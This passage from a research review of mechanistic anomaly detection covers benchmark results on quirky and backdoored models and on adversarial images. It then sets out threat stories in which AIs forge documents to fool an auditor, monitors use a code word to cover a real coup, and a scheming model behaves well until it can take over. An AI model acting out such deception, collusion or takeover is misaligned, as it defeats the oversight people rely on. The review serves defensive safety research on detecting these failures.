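Johnston and colleagues also report separate scores for questions on which Alice and Bob agree. For example, both say that 12 + 14 = 30 is false, Alice because the sum is 26 and Bob because he thinks it is 36. A detector can't tell Alice from Bob on these questions by looking for unusual answers. On Mistral, quantum entropy still scored 0.926 on these questions, compared with 0.964 where the characters disagree. On Llama, it scored slightly higher where they agree, at 0.806 compared with 0.766.

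So the detectors pick up more than the final answer, but they may still be picking up the name. Even when the test data uses new names, the model has to represent whether a name is Alice-like or Bob-like to choose a rule. A detector could respond to that representation and not to how the model then reaches its answer. The scores on agreeing questions can't rule this out, because those prompts also contain both kinds of name.

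A useful control would be a model that can tell the two kinds of name apart but answers the same way for both. Modular addition on Mistral came close to this by accident. Johnston and colleagues list it among the datasets on which the model failed to learn the quirky behaviour, yet the detectors averaged 0.878 on it. In that case at least, the detectors were probably responding to the kind of name rather than to a faulty calculation. Elsewhere, detection tended to be better where the name affected the model's answers more, so sensitivity to the kind of name can't explain all the results.

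Using different detectors did not help much. Johnston and colleagues found that, across datasets and layers, the AUROCs of the Mahalanobis distance on activations had a correlation of 0.97 with those of the local outlier factor, and of 0.99 with those of the detector that counts new sparse autoencoder features. These detectors tend to succeed and fail on the same datasets and layers, which suggests that they mostly draw the same distinction.

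Sparse autoencoder features brought no gain over raw activations. On Llama, the two scores based on them averaged 0.729 and 0.737, compared with 0.741 for the Mahalanobis distance on raw activations and 0.762 for the local outlier factor. Jenner, Rehnberg and Daniels had hoped such features would be useful for MAD. This result is evidence against that, but not strong evidence, because Johnston and colleagues used autoencoders trained on the original Llama model, which may have missed features that appeared only when they fine-tuned the model to be quirky.

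Attribution patching gave a more independent signal, correlating at 0.60 with the Mahalanobis distance on activations. It sometimes did modestly better than chance where activations gave no signal. The reverse was much less common, even though attribution was worse overall. Simple ways of combining the two did not improve detection. In EleutherAI's experiments on Mistral, joining both sets of measurements before scoring gave 0.850 and averaging the two scores gave 0.843, compared with 0.871 for activations alone.

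### Backdoors

Keenan and colleagues tested their method of perturbing the weights mainly on backdoors. For images, they used classifiers from BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoored models, in 25 combinations of four image datasets and seven kinds of trigger. They measured success with the Defense Effectiveness Rating (DER):

DER = [max(0, Δ_ASR) − max(0, Δ_acc) + 1] / 2.

Here Δ_ASR is how far the defence reduces the attack's success rate, and Δ_acc is how far it reduces accuracy on clean images. A defence that cuts the success rate from 98 to 3 per cent and accuracy from 93 to 89 per cent has a DER of (0.95 − 0.04 + 1)/2 = 0.955. A defence that does nothing scores 0.5, so the baseline for comparison is 0.5 rather than zero.

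When the attacker had altered 5 per cent of the training images, the best online version of the method had an average DER of 0.93, and the default version, which uses a plain average, had 0.89. The next best method, an existing detector called STRIP, had 0.83. With access to the whole test batch, the method reached 0.97. It still failed in some cases. For one trigger on the Tiny-ImageNet dataset, two of the three online versions scored 0.5, no better than leaving the model undefended.

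Keenan and colleagues also calculated these ratings using the threshold that gave each detector its highest DER, which requires knowing which images contained the trigger. The comparison with STRIP is reasonable because they chose its threshold the same way, but a real user should expect lower ratings.

When the attacker had altered only 0.1 per cent of the training images, the best online version almost lost its lead, averaging 0.63 against 0.59 for the strongest existing method. Offline detection reached 0.70. Part of this drop may come from the measure, because if a weakly trained backdoor works only 30 per cent of the time, even a perfect defence can't score above 0.65.

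Detectors did better on language models. Keenan and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B to reply with a hostile sentence whenever a certain marker appeared in the prompt. Once the model had learned this thoroughly, most detectors worked well. The Mahalanobis distance on activations had an AUROC of 0.943, and the new method had an AUROC of 1.000. Earlier in training, after 1,024 examples, their AUROCs were 0.779 and 0.999. On Llama 3.1 8B, the new method scored between 0.987 and 0.992.

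In a harder version, each prompt began with a short biography of the user, and the model gave the hostile reply only if the user was a software engineer. No fixed phrase marked the anomaly, so the model had to infer the user's job from context. The Mahalanobis distance's score fell to 0.554, little better than guessing, and the best of the other existing detectors reached 0.761. The new method scored 0.982, its lowest result on any of the language model backdoors. An adversary can also deliberately evade activation-based detectors. The new method still worked when Keenan and colleagues tested this, but the evasion was not designed to fool it.

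These tests were easier than the quirky ones in one respect, because the normal test prompts came from the same kind of data as the trusted prompts. Keenan and colleagues also got a perfect offline AUROC of 1.0 on a quirky model, but they tested only addition, with the fixed names Alice and Bob and test questions no harder than the trusted ones. Mallen and colleagues' much simpler detector had already reached 1.0 on addition with harder test questions. It is unknown how the new method would do on Sentiment with varied names, where the other detectors failed.

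### Adversarial images

Unlike the other test problems, adversarial images don't involve a classifier trained to misbehave. EleutherAI found that the Mahalanobis distance on activations could detect them in a standard image classifier with an AUROC of about 0.8, depending on the layer. In a classifier built to resist such images, it did no better than chance, and a version of attribution patching did only marginally better.

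Keenan and colleagues' offline method scored higher on a standard classifier, with AUROCs from 0.880 to 0.982 across four common ways of generating adversarial images. In a related experiment on a backdoored classifier, they compared clean images, images with the trigger, adversarial images and photographs of house numbers, which the classifier had not been trained to recognise. The four types formed separate groups based on how their losses changed when the weights changed, so the method can distinguish some kinds of anomaly from one another as well as from normal inputs.

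## From test problems to deception and tampering

High scores on backdoors and quirky models matter for safety only if the same detectors would also catch failures that nobody planted. In his introduction, Jenner illustrates such failures with two stories, which he calls overly specific. Both assume that developers are careful enough to run a detector, although he expects a meaningful share of the danger to come from developers who ignore even the safety methods they have.

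### The auditor and the coup

In the first story, AIs run a small company by themselves. The owner wants them to make money without doing anything illegal or underhand, such as starting extra data centres without permission, and a human auditor with AI assistance regularly checks on them. To catch attempts to fool the auditor, the owner adds an output to the AI's network that predicts the auditor's verdict. The owner also monitors the company in detail for a while to collect cases in which nobody tried to deceive anyone.

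In those trusted cases, the predicted verdict is good because the company did nothing too bad. If the AIs later forge documents, the predicted verdict may still be good, but partly because the auditor will miss the forgery. A detector might flag that reason because it played no part in the trusted cases, and the owner could then pay for a more thorough audit.

In the second story, AIs monitor other AIs, and all of them secretly want to stage a coup. The developers train the monitors to report fake coups, so a monitor will usually report a real one too. This training fails if the AIs can signal to the monitor that a coup is real, using a code word only an AI would know. A monitor's "all clear" normally depends on whether it has spotted bad behaviour, but during a real coup it also depends on the code word. Jenner adds a simpler version with a single model that behaves well until it believes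 it can take over.

The AIs in the second story are already scheming when the developers collect the trusted data, and only the attempt itself is anomalous. Jenner finds this scary and would rely on MAD alone in that case only if he were highly confident in it.

### Predicting what people will believe

A reader of Jenner's introduction objected that the trusted mechanism may be the wrong one. A network could learn to predict what people will conclude instead of what actually happened. The two agree on every trusted input, so a search for a circuit that explains the trusted behaviour may find the one that predicts people's conclusions. When a forgery later fools everybody, that circuit still explains the output, so the detector does not flag it.

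This is a serious problem for the company story because the owner deliberately trains the network to predict the auditor. Detection depends on the network basing its predictions on what the company did. If it bases them only on how the paperwork will look, it may process honest and forged paperwork with the same computation.

Jenner replied that this was an important difficulty he had glossed over, and he separated two cases. Sometimes people can establish what happened with enough effort, so they can build a trusted set broad enough that they don't mind flagging everything outside it. That would help with rare, high-stakes failures. In other cases, people can't check the answer however hard they try, so the detector has to generalise from easy trusted cases to hard ones, treating some unfamiliar inputs as normal. Jenner agreed that this requires something more.

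Interpretability is one candidate, since it might reveal that a circuit is simulating people. Jenner also points to an approach by Paul Christiano of ARC that is specific to measurement tampering. A training method in an appendix to Roger and colleagues' paper draws on a similar intuition. Jenner says this method relies on assumptions about which solutions training tends to favour. He is far from confident in it, but considers it more promising than hoping ordinary training produces an honest answer.

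MAD alone therefore doesn't solve ELK, where the hard cases are the ones people can't check. It could make checking less work by showing people where to look. ARC similarly argues in its 2022 proposal that ELK requires a method that generalises to unfamiliar situations, whereas for deceptive models it may be acceptable to flag every unfamiliar situation and have people examine it.

### One motive throughout

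A scheming model arguably does everything for the same reason. It behaves well in training and attacks later because both serve its goals. If "the model pursues its goals" counts as an explanation, the attack is not anomalous.

Jenner raises this concern himself and answers that such an explanation is too shallow. An adequate one would also have to explain why the model thinks a particular output is good for its goals, and he hopes this would include the model's belief about whether it can take over.

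That assumes a lot about the network. Suppose a model computes on every training input whether it could take over, and the answer is always no. This computation is then part of the normal explanation. When the answer changes, no new part of the network becomes active, so the detector would have to pick up that a familiar part has taken an unfamiliar value and that this value has changed the output. This seems possible if the network represents its chances of success distinctly and those chances vary little across the trusted data, but neither condition is guaranteed.

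In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), a sequence of posts written after he left ARC, David Matolcsi doubts that "usual reasons" can be defined at a suitable level of detail. He argues that a narrow definition would produce many false alarms, and a broad one would cover the betrayal. He adds that a deceptive model might already have committed small, invisible acts of subversion in training, in which case the trusted set would contain milder versions of what the detector is meant to catch.

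### Backdoors as stand-ins

*Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* acknowledges an important difference between backdoors and a treacherous turn. A backdoored model is trained on examples of the bad behaviour, whereas a scheming model would behave badly "zero-shot", without any such examples. Natural mechanism distinction has the same weakness as backdoors, because pretraining has already taught the model both behaviours.

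Backdoors may be too easy to detect, because training on a trigger may build a separate mechanism for it, whereas a schemer might attack using the same general planning ability that it uses for ordinary work. But backdoors can also be made harder to detect than natural failures. In a version of the test that ARC describes, the defender must commit to a detection method before an attacker decides how to insert the backdoor. ARC would count reliable wins by the defender as meaningful evidence that people can tell mechanisms apart.

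Jenner, Rehnberg and Daniels suggest two proxies that avoid explicit training on the bad behaviour. One is adversarial examples, on which detectors have so far had mixed results. The other is broken spurious correlations. An image classifier might learn to recognise cows partly by the grass around them, and researchers could then show it a cow on a beach. Nobody trained the model to fail on that picture, and the researchers know which correlation they broke. Both proxies capture the lack of training on the bad behaviour but not the deception, because neither involves a model with a plan. The three say they would welcome better proxies.

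A reader commenting on their post proposed another test problem, which is to find a string of text that forces a language model to give the same answer, say 170, to any arithmetic question. The answer then no longer depends on the question, so the model does seem to give it for a different reason than usual. Even here the labels are uncertain, because when 170 happens to be correct, nobody knows how much the model relied on the string and how much on arithmetic. Wrong answers are more clearly anomalous, but they may also be much easier to detect.

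Jenner, Rehnberg and Daniels admit that it may be hard to tell whether any benchmark with known answers is a good stand-in. They propose success on many different benchmarks at once as the standard. The results on quirky models are discouraging by that standard, since none of the detectors that Johnston and colleagues tried worked across all models and tasks.

They propose several attacks on detectors, including fine-tuning a model to evade one. They regard many of these as conservative tests because the attacks would be harder to withstand than some applications require. A related experiment would train a model against a detector to see whether it stops tampering or just learns to avoid detection. This matters for the company story because Jenner suggests treating suspicious activity as malign, and training the AIs to avoid it, when even a detailed audit can't settle what happened.

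Developers could also invent examples of takeover attempts and train a specialised classifier on them. Jenner, Rehnberg and Daniels find it plausible that work on specific applications like this would be better overall, though they expect general methods to help build a systematic understanding of what works. The tampering benchmark gives some support to specialisation, since the best technique on two of its four tasks learned from examples of inconsistent measurements.

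Another objection is that AI control, which tries to keep even scheming models from doing serious harm, makes MAD unnecessary in the short term, while a worst-case approach like ARC's makes more sense in the long term. They reply that people should pursue all three in parallel. Jenner's coup story suggests that MAD might add to control by checking monitors that the developers can't fully trust.

### Rare failures and false alarms

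Even if a detector performed as well in practice as on the benchmarks, most of its flags could be false alarms, because the worst failures are rare. Suppose 100,000 inputs include 10 anomalies, and the detector catches 90 per cent of anomalies and wrongly flags 5 per cent of normal inputs. It finds 9 anomalies and raises about 5,000 false alarms (0.05 × 99,990), so only about one flag in 560 is real. For half its flags to be real while it still caught 9 anomalies, it could wrongly flag only about 0.009 per cent of normal inputs.

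With this detector, the company's owner would need to thoroughly audit about 5 per cent of cases instead of all of them, which might be worthwhile. If the owner could do only 100 audits, the threshold would have to be much higher, and the owner could not tell from an AUROC how many of the 10 anomalies would still exceed it.

For a takeover attempt, the missed anomaly matters more. If the detector had an independent 90 per cent chance of catching each of the 10 anomalies, it would catch them all 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35 per cent of the time. Real attempts might resemble one another, in which case the detector could catch all of them or none.

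People also need a safe way to respond to an alarm. ARC suggests shutting the system down and retraining it on the input that caused the alarm, but acknowledges that this may not be enough if even a temporary shutdown could be catastrophic, or if nobody can judge the right behaviour on that input.

ARC's own scheme is a form of the per-input search for an explanation that fits the trusted data but not the new input. It would produce some false alarms by design, because the explanation has to account for only 1 − *ε* of the trusted behaviour, where *ε* is larger than the share of trusted cases that might involve tampering. Suppose three harmless reasons lie behind 90, 9.5 and 0.5 per cent of cases, and *ε* is 1 per cent. The first two reasons explain 99.5 per cent, which is more than the required 99, so the detector flags every input that depends on the third. ARC considers false alarms on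 familiar inputs mild and manageable, but expects much worse ones when an AI has to do something new.

### Matolcsi's critique

Matolcsi thinks these worse false alarms could be common. His example, a more extreme version of ARC's clever defence, is an AI that shoots down a robber's swarm of nanobots with a swarm of its own. Others at ARC agreed that such outlandish events would probably cause false alarms, but Matolcsi suspects that even a slightly different drilling machine might be enough to cause one. He says the disagreement is hard to settle because nobody has anything close to a working algorithm.

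ARC's proposed solution uses more than one sensor. Suppose the diamond sits on a pressure plate in view of a camera. After a successful defence, both readings look right for the same reason, that the diamond is safe, whereas after tampering each looks right because somebody interfered with that sensor. The detector would therefore look for an explanation that accounts for each reading separately but not for their agreement, and flag the input if it found one.

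In the version Matolcsi describes, the test removes some of the AI's actions and predicts what the sensors would show. With half of its actions removed, an honest defence might lose the diamond, but the cameras would still agree, whereas a tampering plan might leave one camera showing the diamond and another showing an empty vault. Matolcsi finds this clever but gives cases where it fails. An AI could hire people to do the tampering, and removing half of its actions might then stop the whole plan without making the cameras disagree. Or a robber might attack every camera while the AI honestly defends them all. Removing half of the defence would then make the cameras disagree, so the detector would flag the honest AI. ARC acknowledges this second weakness and had no solution when Matolcsi wrote.

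These objections also apply to empirical detectors. The shift from easy to hard questions in the quirky datasets is a small version of the nanobot problem, and it already caused trouble for them. A classifier that learns from inconsistent measurements has little to learn from if tampering always succeeds or fails as a whole. The trusted data could also contain subversion, whichever detector is used.

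The critique also questions ARC's reliance on explanations. ARC often studies a simplified problem with a slow model that people trust and a faster one that they don't. An anomaly is any case where the fast model would act differently from the slow one, and the detector has to find it without running the slow model. This setup makes clear what counts as an anomaly, but Matolcsi doesn't see how it helps to find one. For example, a strong chess network and an exhaustive search of the game often choose the same move, but he can't imagine matching the network's activations to steps in the search.

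He is also concerned about facts that a model picked up from its data. GPT-2, an early language model, continues "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text did, and the network contains no deeper explanation. A method that searches for explanations has to treat some patterns like this as given. But if it also treats "the model behaves nicely when asked to" as given, it will reveal nothing about deception. Detectors based on activations or losses avoid this problem because they don't use explanations, but this also gives us a weaker reason to expect that they will respond to the right differences.

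An ARC researcher who replied to Matolcsi gave a different case for the work. The researcher personally thought the best reason for it was an intermediate goal, a formal theory of heuristic arguments that applies convincingly to neural networks, and saw MAD as a proof of concept that is open to revision. The researcher named false alarms in MAD among the biggest objections, and later conceded that no realistic alignment application could avoid the problem of facts learned from data. ARC recommended the posts to readers who want to understand the objections to its plans.

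### ARC's current position

ARC has since made MAD less central to its plans. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, which gives one researcher's view, not ARC's, lists five ingredients for aligning a powerful AI and marks MAD as optional. The main plan is to estimate from a model's internal structure how often it would cause a catastrophe, then train the model to lower that estimate. This estimate could be made without first seeing a catastrophic output in testing.

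According to the overview, nobody has turned MAD into a mathematically well-defined conjecture, let alone provided serious evidence for one. Its author can't say how MAD would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can, though many colleagues remain optimistic. If MAD did work, the author thinks it would solve both deceptive alignment and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. For now, ARC has mostly set MAD aside while it tries to understand why models perform well.

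That decision reflects the state of the theory and is little evidence about whether simpler detectors can be useful. However, one of the overview's arguments also applies to them. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient inspection of its code reveals more than its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled this way, studying the finished network would be hopeless in the worst case, so ARC plans to record structure as it forms during training. The detectors tested so far examine finished networks. They may still work on ordinary networks, but they aren't guaranteed to work on scrambled ones.

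Christiano rejoined ARC as executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He still believes explanations could help developers train models on the causes of what they observe, which is the idea behind MAD. But ARC has done little recently to develop this idea, because he expects the main bottleneck to be finding explanations in the first place.

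In the comments, Christiano describes how a successful estimator might catch a takeover. People would use it to estimate how likely it is that something would look horribly wrong if they investigated, and the estimate would jump when the attempt began. It would not jump if no investigation could reveal the takeover. To cover that case, the method would have to refer to the causes of people's observations as well as the observations, and he says his ideas about how to do that are "far from a complete story".
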